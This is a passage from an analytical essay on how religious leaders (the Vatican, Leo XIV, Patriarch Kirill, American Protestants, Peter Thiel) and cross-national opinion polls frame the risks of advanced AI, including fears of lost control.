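LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical. Both think extinction would be terrible. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and doubts that people would get a second chance. Koçak and colleagues point out that theories that attribute disagreement about risk to cultural assumptions and moral values would not predict this pattern.

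The result counts against the idea that the two sides have different religions, but it doesn't rule out cultural influence. A person's upbringing could affect their forecasts as easily as it affects their values, and could make a sudden catastrophe seem plausible to one guest and absurd to another. The study covers only the reasons guests gave or implied. Its guests also all appeared on one American podcast, so if they share a cultural assumption, comparing them won't reveal it.

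### From stories to policy

Thelot wants policymakers to give the warnings less weight. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask how such stories might already be influencing policy. They compare one text from each of three camps: a statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru founded DAIR, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants affected communities to decide what researchers build and refuse to build.

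Oldenburg and Papyshev say that all three accounts present a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. This structure is weak evidence that an account is religious, because DAIR's text has it too, with an unjust present, a decisive struggle and the promise of "better futures". Many political movements would also fit. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "fatalistic", which is too strong, since people who thought the outcome was settled would have no reason to campaign for a halt.

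Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions about a predictable future in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts many systems into risk categories in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, on the assumption that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether the stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out. Until someone does that research, the evidence for a link between manifesto and law is only resemblance, as it is for the link between Revelation and MIRI. Officials might have chosen a computing threshold simply because computing power is easy to measure.

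## What religious bodies have said about AI

Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, openly cites the Book of Revelation when he discusses AI, whereas Geraci has to argue that secular writers about AI borrowed from it. In November 2026 Kirill told a congress in Moscow that the prophecies of the Apocalypse had never seemed so close to coming true, and he gave AI as the reason. Other religious leaders have worried more about war, work, idolatry and the power of a few companies, though some also discuss the survival of humanity.

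### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on how AI differs from human intelligence, includes a short passage on existential risk. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote the note, and Pope Francis approved it.

The passage comes in the section on war. The drafters first repeat Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. They then argue that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that can destroy on a large scale, and say that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself. They write that "this danger demands serious attention". In the next paragraph, however, they describe AI as an extension of human power and call it more urgent to worry about malicious people misusing it.

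The drafters therefore agree with the existential-risk view that extinction is worth taking seriously, but for different reasons. The paperclip-maker could cause extinction without weapons or a malicious owner. A government that relied on the note alone would watch armies and criminals, and could miss a well-meaning company that had trained its system towards the wrong goal.

The note's general advice also fits ordinary harms better than irreversible ones. The Vatican drafters say the effects of AI are not always predictable at first, so people should respond as those effects become clearer. Responses should come from every level of society, including users and families, under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which leaves each decision to the lowest level that can handle it. A school could respond this way to pupils who use chatbots to do their homework. But this is trial and error,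 which Bostrom rules out for existential risks.

Near its end, *Antiqua et Nova* discusses idolatry. It quotes a psalm about idols that have mouths but do not speak, and says AI could be more seductive than a statue because it does speak, or seems to, with a reference to the speaking image of the beast in Revelation 13. It adds that AI is only "a pale reflection of humanity", so people who worship it are worshipping themselves.

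Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) treats idolatry as the essential teaching of the note, which overstates the importance of a few paragraphs out of more than a hundred. Still, this danger is unlike the others because better alignment would not remove it. A machine that always gave good advice would probably attract more worshippers than one that often lied. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come close to the same point from a secular direction. Mint quotes him as saying that ascribing "religious force" to AI models, or surrendering human judgement to them, is a real safety issue. (He was distancing OpenAI from its rival Anthropic at the time, so he had a commercial reason to say it.)

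### Leo XIV and the Tower of Babel

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. That letter, about factory workers and their employers, defended private property but also insisted on fair wages and workers' right to organise. Leo XIV said soon after his election that he chose his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

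The date therefore indicates that he sees AI as part of the history of owners and workers, on which the Vatican already has more than a century of teaching, rather than a history of dangerous minds. Čapek did something similar in *R.U.R.*, although in the play the machines were the workers.

Leo's main biblical comparison is with the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start building a city and a tower that will reach heaven, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language so they can no longer work together, and building stops. The encyclical warns of "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means" (quoted in Mint) and calls this an old temptation in a technical form.

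God is the only powerful non-human mind in the Babel story. The danger comes from the builders, not from the tower, which has no goals and doesn't turn on them. Leo's warning would apply even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly, because an owner can use an obedient machine to treat people as means. A permanently dehumanised society might meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, but most of the harms Leo's warning covers would be smaller and reversible.

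Babel is also an awkward model for stopping a dangerous project. God halts the building by making cooperation impossible, but governments would have to cooperate much better than they do now to halt the development of superintelligence.

Leo also denies that AI is ever neutral. He had argued in a 2025 post on X that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". This usefully corrects the idea that a tool is only as good or bad as its user, since somebody chooses what a model learns from and which answers score highly. But the alignment problem is that developers may hold an admirable vision of humanity and still build a system that doesn't act on it.

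His call to "disarm" AI may mean taking it out of the contest for military and commercial power, rather than banning it. He used the same verb four days after his election, when he asked journalists to disarm words, and he clearly wanted them to keep writing. Taking AI out of that contest would reduce the pressure to hurry, which Song and Zeng also want to do, but engineers would still need to work out how to make a system safe.

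Leo has warned about "extremely rich people" who invest in AI and ignore the value of human beings, as Clarence-Smith quotes him in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid*. He also works with the industry. At the launch of the encyclical, he thanked "Mr Olah", evidently Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026) reports that the day after signing the encyclical, he had set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions.

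Working with AI companies carries some risk for the Vatican. Mint mentions a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its position on whether AI could be conscious. Whatever Anthropic's motives in this case, a company that makes AI has an interest in what a church with over a billion members says about the technology.

### Kirill's warning

Kirill spoke on 26 November 2026 at the World Russian People's Council, a forum of clergy, officials and public figures that he heads. He said that some people already take AI's advice as unquestionable truth. Others, he said, fear that an AI controlling everything that keeps people alive, with an army of robots to do the work, might decide that people were "a superfluous link" in the production chain. Life.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение Апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* gives the full passage, which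 leads directly into his remark about the Apocalypse. Kirill attributes the fear to others, but according to Vesti.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл*, he thinks the scientists who worry about losing control of AI have serious grounds.

This is closer to the paperclip factory than anything in the Vatican's Babel comparison is, although Kirill doesn't explain why a machine would make that decision.

Ta Nea's *Η Αποκάλυψη του Ιωάννη και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Patriarch Kirill accepted that AI had overtaken people at chess, translation and processing information. He thinks people are still superior in will and morality, and that they can keep AI under control only through these. Vedomosti's *Патриарх Кирилл увидел в развитии ИИ приближение апокалипсиса* (2026) quotes his conclusion that only faith in God gives people a chance of doing so.

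Strength of will would help against the first of Kirill's two dangers, since a person can refuse to let a chatbot make decisions. It would do little against a robot army that already controls the food and electricity. People would have needed that will earlier, when they could still choose not to build the army or not to put one system in charge of it, and they wouldn't need to be religious to make that choice.

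Kirill also says Russia has a special task. In Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ*, he says Russians "bear responsibility before the whole world" because their country has kept a religious view of the world. Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026) quotes him on the country's "advanced technology and deep faith".

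In the rest of the speech, as reproduced in Ivanov's *Религиозное мировоззрение — это гарантия суверенитета всего человечества*, Kirill prepares for this by saying that those who want to enslave humanity used to rely on weapons, and now also use finance, information and ways of influencing minds. In its closing declaration, printed in Radonezh's *Соборное слово XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026), the council calls Russia a "restraining force" against leaders with global ambitions and praises its soldiers in Ukraine. It also says the evolution of AI is slipping out of control and asks for international measures to reduce the risks. But it is more concerned that people may lose themselves by letting machines choose for them, and it says the decisive measures are the ones each person takes.

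Two years earlier, Kirill had told the same council not to worry about nuclear war. He said that Russia's enemies were using "alarmism" about it to frighten people, and that Christians do not fear the so-called end of the world because they are waiting for Jesus. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024) reported the speech. Vedomosti reports that in 2025 he asked the Russian parliament to consider limiting AI because it was more dangerous than nuclear energy.

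The two positions can be reconciled. Kirill told parliament that the Antichrist will gain power only if society supports him, so a Christian could welcome the end and still have a duty to resist whatever makes people easier to deceive. But the difference also suits the Russian government, which has threatened to use its nuclear weapons and lags behind American companies in AI. Kirill's church also wants some control over AI. Kommersant reports that in October it proposed regulating AI-generated content jointly with the state. Either way, Kirill's belief in Revelation did not determine how much he feared a technology that could kill everyone.

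### American Protestants

In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its evangelical signatories expect AI that will "far surpass many human abilities", but they write that they do not fear the future because "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan".

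This is the plainest form of the assurance found in the scriptural stories, and like them it covers only humanity as a whole. The signatories also deny that people can hand their moral responsibility to machines, so their confidence in God does not excuse carelessness. They wrote before ChatGPT, when superhuman AI seemed more distant to most readers.

By May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to President Trump, were asking him to be cautious about AI. In an open letter, they supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Opposition to such machines is a central part of the existential-risk view, and Moore and Rodriguez found no conflict between it and their religion.

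American churches have since given AI more attention. Mint reports that the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), one of the older and more liberal denominations, held a summit on it in August 2026, and that the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) issued a policy statement that autumn. Walter Kim, the NAE's president, told the newspaper that believers had begun to see AI as raising "the larger question of what does it mean to be human?" Like Leo, Kim would have reason to ask this even about a machine that was completely under human control.

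Mint's report also describes Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old preacher who believes AI is dangerous but opposes slowing its development. He leads a Baptist congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina. In a sermon on Revelation, he told them that "AI wants to be God" and explained how its surveillance powers could serve the rulers of the last days. In about fifty years of preaching, he has never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. But he hopes AI will find cures, and agrees with Trump that America shouldn't let China get ahead.

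Hutchinson expects the rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven. In many versions of this belief, it happens before the worst disasters begin. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", though it bothers him for people who are not ready. His position is consistent, because if the disaster is part of a fixed plan and believers will escape it, the urgent task is to convert people, and pausing the training of AI models would achieve little. Critics who attribute the existential-risk view to belief in an apocalypse tend to overlook that a literal belief in one can make warnings about AI sound true while removing the reason to act on them.

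### Agreements between religions

Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist leaders have joined the Vatican in signing the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a short charter first signed in 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others. In January 2023 the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed it at the Vatican. In July 2024 leaders from several Asian religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, signed it in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose as a reminder of what destructive technology can do.

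The signatories commit themselves to transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The charter contains nothing specifically Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist about powerful minds. A company could have written most of it, and two of the first signatories were companies. In the charter, as in the AI principles that Younas collected, traditions with different stories agree, but on rules so general that they are easy to accept. None of the six principles deals directly with a machine that people can't switch off.

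Jewish legal scholars have been more specific. In 2019 the law committee of the Conservative movement approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. He asks who is liable when such a machine causes harm and whether a machine could perform a religious duty. The second question has an old precedent. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, whose son Jacob Emden wrote about the golem of Chelm, considered whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer and decided that it could not. Neither question depends on whether machines will overpower humanity, and the first becomes more pressing as people hand more tasks to machines.

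### A ban on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is about the danger of losing control. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on existential risk, published it in October 2025 with signatures from Hinton, Bengio and many people outside computer science. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists the possible loss of jobs, freedom, dignity and control, and then human extinction.

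Its religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and theologian who has advised the Vatican on AI. He also helped promote the *Rome Call*, so he has supported both a charter of general good conduct and a ban on one specific technology. His signature commits only him, but it shows that a Catholic theologian close to the Vatican considers the two causes compatible.

Of the two conditions, only the first is about safety. Even if every scientist trusted a superintelligence, the public could refuse consent because people did not want to live under it or thought building it was blasphemous. This gives religious believers a say that technical arguments cannot override, and partly answers the decolonial question of who decides. The statement does not specify how to measure the consent of eight billion people.

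Signatures like Benanti's are weak evidence that religious traditions lead to the existential-risk view on their own. The institute seeks out religious leaders and has offered grants for religious projects on AI, so some of the agreement comes from persuasion. The agreement can still be sincere, since most people learn about technical dangers from someone else.

### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

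The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, reads the same scriptures as a warning about people who want to restrain AI. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and journalists obtained recordings. He said the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in earlier centuries, but in this century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel once funded.

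Thiel doesn't claim that AI is safe, and in an interview with *The New York Times* that June he accepted that technology brings existential risks. But he argued that a tyrant could use fear of those risks to take over the world. The usual remedy for a global danger is global control, so someone who talks constantly about Armageddon can persuade people to accept a world government. Thiel connects this with Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which sudden destruction comes when people are saying "peace and safety".

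Apart from the Antichrist, Thiel's worry is about permanent tyranny, which Zhao's *tianxia* also raises. Thiel thinks such a tyranny is more likely or worse than the danger from machines. To show that, he would need to explain why limits on AI would grow into a world government. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has not led to one, although it has been in force since 1970, nearly every country has joined it, and inspectors visit their power stations under its terms. Thiel has also invested in technology companies, so regulation would cost him money, but that doesn't show he is wrong.

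The scriptural part of the case is weaker. The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in two short letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come and identify them as people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. Neither letter mentions stopping science. John's definition would cover Yudkowsky, who is an atheist from a Jewish family, but it would also cover most of the people who build AI.

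Thiel also relies on the *katechon*, Greek for "the one who restrains". In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, this unnamed force or person holds back the "man of lawlessness" until the proper time. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party, used the idea to defend strong states, and Thiel has said that the United States could be the restrainer or become the Antichrist's power. Thiel has studied the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver's criticism of Schmitt. Palaver argued in the 1990s that the restrainer uses violence to hold off violence, and so comes to resemble what it restrains. In his view, Christians should follow Jesus and not look for a strongman to delay the end.

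The "restraining force" in the Moscow declaration comes from the same passage. Kirill's council and Thiel both fear a power that rules the whole world, and each believes their own country must hold it back. But the council wants international measures against the risks of AI, while Thiel thinks such measures are how that power will arise. Paul doesn't say who the restrainer is, so readers can't tell from the verse which of them is right.

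### The statements compared

| Source | Where does the mind come from? | What does it want? | Who answers for it? | What stops it? | Does the world survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | Human work and human data | Nothing of its own | Everyone who makes or uses it, each for their part | Human control and moral judgement | Perhaps not, if weapons run out of control |
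| Leo XIV | Builders like those at Babel | What its makers build into it | Its makers and rich investors | Putting it at the service of people | The danger he stresses is a dehumanised world |
| Kirill | Scientists who are now alarmed | Perhaps to do without people | Every person, and Russia on behalf of the world | Will and morality, through faith | The end seems near, though his council is hopeful |
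| Evangelical principles of 2019 | People, using gifts from God | Nothing that could replace God's purposes | People, who can't pass on their responsibility | God's plan | God's plan for it can't fail |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI companies | Unspecified | Whoever builds or permits it, by implication | A prohibition, until two conditions hold | Perhaps not |
| Thiel | Scientists and companies | He fears what its opponents want | People who use fear of it to gain power | For the Antichrist, a restrainer | A world tyranny is the greater danger |

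Five of these six statements come from Christians, who agree on little except where AI comes from. Knowing only that a speaker is Christian is not enough to predict whether he fears AI, its owners or its critics. Kirill's and Thiel's political loyalties predict their positions better than the Bible does.

The statements differ on who is responsible for AI. Leo criticizes rich investors, whom governments can tax, regulate or sue. The Vatican note spreads responsibility across everyone who makes or uses AI, which is fair but makes it easy for each of them to blame the others, as the managers do in *R.U.R.* The Moscow declaration goes furthest, treating each person's own choices as decisive. But someone who never uses a chatbot could follow that advice perfectly and still die if a company on another continent lost control of its system.

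### Whom religious leaders speak for

An encyclical is one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue, and Catholics are supposed to give its moral teaching serious assent. They have more freedom on practical questions, such as whether a particular law would work. A note like *Antiqua et Nova* ranks lower. Filipović, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, points out that the note summarises what Francis and various Vatican offices had already said.

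Official religious statements don't always change people's minds. In 2015 Francis published an encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, and Nan Li and colleagues compared surveys of Americans from before and after it. They found no direct effect on how seriously people took climate change. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical tended to find the pope less credible on the subject rather than become more concerned about it. Leo may have an easier task, because American opinion on AI was less divided by party in 2026 than opinion on the climate was in 2015. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an encyclical as a report of what Catholics believe.

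The other leaders have weaker claims to speak for believers. Kirill's council is a public forum, not a synod of bishops. It adopted its declaration unanimously, but that is weak evidence of what ordinary churchgoers think in a country where open dissent is dangerous. Several other Orthodox churches have also broken with Kirill or criticised him over the war in Ukraine. The NAE represents about forty denominations, but it can't require individual pastors to agree with it. Sunni Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no equivalent of a pope, so each signature from these religions on the *Rome Call* represents one scholar or organisation.

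Religious leaders can still influence politics even if they do not represent their members' opinions. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Mint that when people are frightened about institutions they depend on, churches are "really good" at giving them a way to campaign. Unlike most groups that campaign about AI, a congregation already has a building, a mailing list and a weekly meeting.

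## Surveys and fieldwork on how publics differ

If stories about powerful minds change how people judge AI, people outside the West should fear it less than Westerners do. Polls in dozens of countries now measure public opinion of AI directly, so researchers no longer have to infer it from what philosophers and religious leaders say. The polls give the prediction some support, but the ranking of countries varies greatly with the question asked.

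### Concern and hope by country

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a spring 2025 survey of nationally representative samples in 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to people by phone in most rich countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Brazil. They asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Across the countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. No country had more than three in ten people who were mainly excited.

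About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%. That fits the prediction that Western publics are more concerned. Brazil's result seems to contradict it, unless Brazil counts as Western because most Brazilians are Christians and speak a European language. Critics who contrast the West with other cultures rarely say which countries they count as Western.

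A newer poll fits the critics' view better. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) found a similar gap in 16 countries. Three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa said they trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

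The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries each year whether they agree with statements about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index report, presents the answers from 2025. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people said that AI products made them nervous. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years, and people in these four countries were also more excited than nervous.

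India complicates this picture. The share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points in one year, the sharpest rise anywhere, while excitement rose by only 2. The stories Indians grow up with can't have changed much in a year, so something else caused the shift, though the stories might still help to explain where Indian opinion started.

All these polls measure hope and fear together. Someone who expects AI to make society better on balance may also think it dangerous. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) comes closer to measuring fear alone. In an online survey of 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025, respondents said how serious a problem they considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan published the answers of Generation Z, people born from about 1997 onwards. The share who answered "very serious" was highest in India and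 the United States (40% each), followed by Indonesia and South Africa (39% each). It was lowest in Japan and Thailand (12% each), followed by China and Italy (13% each).

These figures allow a direct test of the prediction, and among young people, at least, the West as a whole does not stand out. The simple average is about 24% across the twelve countries of Europe, North America (without Mexico) and Australia, and about 26% across the other 21. If the five Latin American countries count as Western, both averages are about 25.5%.

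Opinions in the same country can also look very different from one survey to another:

| Country | Adults mainly concerned (Pew) | Generation Z calling the dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About half | 40% |
| Australia | About half | 34% |
| Brazil | About half | 23% |
| Italy | About half | 13% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

Italians are among the most worried in one column and among the least worried in the other. Age probably explains some of this. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 18% of those under 35 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). Both age groups have heard the same myths about Talos and Pandora, but they differ more about AI than most pairs of countries do.

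Western countries also differ among themselves. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians consistently more negative than Danes, French, Germans, Italians and Spaniards. The books and films that critics blame for the fear of AI are mostly in English, so this result fits a narrower version of their claim, that the fear is specific to English-speaking culture. But continental Europeans have watched the *Terminator* films too, so exposure to such films may not explain the difference.

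### Concern is not belief in extinction

None of these surveys included a question about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and no large poll appears to have included one with the same wording both inside and outside the West. This is a serious gap because the critics' claim is about existential risk, and people who call the dangers of AI very serious may be thinking of their jobs or fake videos. Song's claim that there is less panic in China about existential risk could therefore be true even if young Chinese people worry a great deal about unemployment, or false even if they seem calm in general.

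*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, cites an older survey in which 34% of Americans thought that high-level AI might be harmful, but only 12% feared a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the share of worried people who fear a catastrophe is also about a third in India or Indonesia, and polls about concern would not reveal it.

The Elders, a group of retired political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, polled people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. The group's *Existential threats* reports that 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. "Significant" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. About 80% were worried about automation, and about 80% about cyberattacks, both more ordinary dangers than extinction. The published summary combines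 the five countries, so it doesn't show whether Americans differed from the rest.

Fear of losing control does not appear to be confined to the West. Many people in the Public First poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control", although GZERO Media does not say how many lived in each country. Hampson and colleagues found that confidence in AI fell when people heard terms such as "superintelligence". They think the words bring dystopian images to mind. Alternatively, people may have understood the words correctly and judged a system far more capable than humans to be riskier than a simple one such as a spam filter.

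The polling company Gallup found that many people had mixed feelings about AI when it prepared a survey for more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some in South Africa called every kind of AI "ChatGPT". When interviewers asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose. One South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the fifteenth employee of his company, but uneasy about what it would do to jobs in his country. He also said, "This thing is gonna kill us", because he thought it knew how people think and therefore knew their weaknesses.

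His reason is close to part of the standard argument, that a machine that understands people can outwit them. Most polls would have counted him as a user, an enthusiast or a worrier, depending on the question. Gallup has since replaced the choice with a yes-or-no question about each feeling.

Calm people may also want strict limits on AI. The Elders' summary of other research reports that 79% of Chinese people think AI development should pause, compared with 68% in France. The figure for China is weak evidence without the wording of the question or a description of the sample. Still, it suggests that a low level of alarm may not mean consent to whatever AI companies do, especially in a country where people expect the government to step in. Hampson and colleagues found the same combination in Africa and the Middle East, where people had the warmest views of AI and the strongest support for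 regulating it.

### Japan and its robots

Japan is the usual example of a country whose traditions make people welcome machines. In Shinto, the country's oldest religion, spirits called *kami* can dwell in trees, rocks and waterfalls. Many writers extend this kind of belief, known as animism, to robots. The cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, who created the robot boy Astro Boy in the early 1950s, said that Japanese people do not set humans above the rest of the world and so accept robots as easily as they accept insects and rocks. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots share the Buddha nature, the capacity for awakening. Joi Ito drew the contrast with the West in the title of a 2018 article, "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not".

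Some evidence supports the claim. Priests at a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, have held funerals for hundreds of Aibos, robot dogs that Sony had stopped repairing. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for worn-out needles and old dolls.

Researchers who measured attitudes in the 2000s did not find the Japanese enthusiasm for robots that the claim predicts. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries a 14-item questionnaire about interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and emotions in dealing with them. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans and the rest mostly from universities, so they didn't represent their countries. Still, recruiting among Aibo fans should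 have turned up many Japanese enthusiasts if Japan had an unusually large number of them.

People may give polite answers on a questionnaire, and politeness varies between countries. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) tried to get round this with an implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who connects robots with danger will be quicker when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do. The researchers compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots. The researchers concluded that factors other than attitudes, such as the economy and government policy, explained why Japan used so many robots.

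Both studies are now old. Their participants were thinking of robot dogs and factory arms, and university staff don't represent the population of any country. But more recent and much larger surveys about AI have not found the enthusiasm either. In Stanford HAI's summary, Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI of any country. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, from March 2026, compares earlier Ipsos results and finds that Japanese opinion is closer to opinion in several Western countries than elsewhere in Asia.

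The foundation's article offers three explanations, none of which involves religion. First, Japanese people expect little of their economy, and those who fear losing their jobs to a machine tend to dislike AI. Second, Japanese people have little trust in government and business, which are promoting AI. Third, they use AI less than people elsewhere. About 19% of Japanese employees used it at work, compared with 30–55% in other countries with comparable data. Many non-users said they didn't need it.

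Stanford HAI lists Japan with Nigeria, Mexico and India among the countries where more than 60% of people expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. If the figure is right, the first explanation, job fears, can't be the main reason for Japanese coolness toward AI. But the figure may be a mistake, because the chart beside that passage shows answers to a different question. The low-use explanation has a different weakness. People who already dislike AI have less reason to try it, as the foundation admits.

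"Pessimism" may also be too strong a word. Only 12% of young Japanese people in GlobeScan's survey called the dangers of AI very serious, so they seem no more alarmed than enthusiastic. All of these results would make sense if the public mostly thought AI didn't concern them.

A defender of the animist claim could fairly reply that it is about people feeling at ease with a household robot that has a face, not with a chatbot belonging to an American company. But that makes the claim much less relevant to existential risk, because a superintelligence running in a data centre would have no face and would not be in anybody's house. Even the claim about homes is doubtful, since *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that Japanese respondents opposed the use of AI in bringing up children and in personal care.

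Anthropologists have looked at who repeats the claim that Japan loves robots and the West fears them, and why. For a chapter in Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2024), Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White studied engineers in Japan who try to give companion robots *kokoro*, which means heart, mind and feeling together. Katsuno and White treat the contrast between Japan and the West as something people use. Engineers can present a product as the expression of a national gift for feeling, and officials can present the industry as a reason for national pride. The contrast may still be true, but its popularity with people who benefit from it is not evidence for it.

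The Japanese state has had practical reasons to favour the idea. The population is ageing, there are too few carers, and governments have been reluctant to admit many immigrants. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes a 2007 government plan that pictured an ordinary family of 2025 with a household robot. She argues that officials saw robots as a way to preserve the traditional family without foreign workers. James Wright, another anthropologist, watched staff at a Japanese nursing home try out care robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he reports that the robots created extra work, because staff had to fetch them, clean them and monitor them while residents used them. The carers judged the robots by whether they helped, as carers in Sweden or Canada presumably would.

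### India and the Middle East

Geraci, who traced the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought, also interviewed scientists and engineers in India. If those hopes depend on that religious background, they should be rarer where most people are Hindus. In his work on Bangalore, the centre of India's technology industry, he found little of the American enthusiasm for uploading minds, though the idea had begun to circulate.

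This supports Geraci's history of the hopes better than it supports the critics' claim about the fears. An engineer who doesn't want to live for ever in a computer may still think that a computer could kill her. Most American scientists don't expect to upload their minds either, so engineers in Bangalore should be compared with ordinary engineers in California, not with Kurzweil. Religion is also only one of the differences between the two countries. Geraci points out that conflict with the Soviet Union influenced American science, popular culture and religion. India stayed outside the two Cold War alliances, and its schoolchildren, unlike American ones, did not have nuclear attack drills.

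Geraci also describes how Indian scientists include machines in religious life. At Ayudha Puja, part of an autumn festival, people clean their tools and decorate them with flowers and sandalwood paste, and in laboratories and offices these tools include instruments and computers. The ritual may not show a friendlier attitude to machines, because people can treat a thing as sacred while knowing that it kills. *Ayudha* means "weapon", and soldiers have long honoured their swords and guns on the same day. Many of the 40% of young Indians who told GlobeScan that the dangers of AI are very serious will have seen a computer decorated for the festival.

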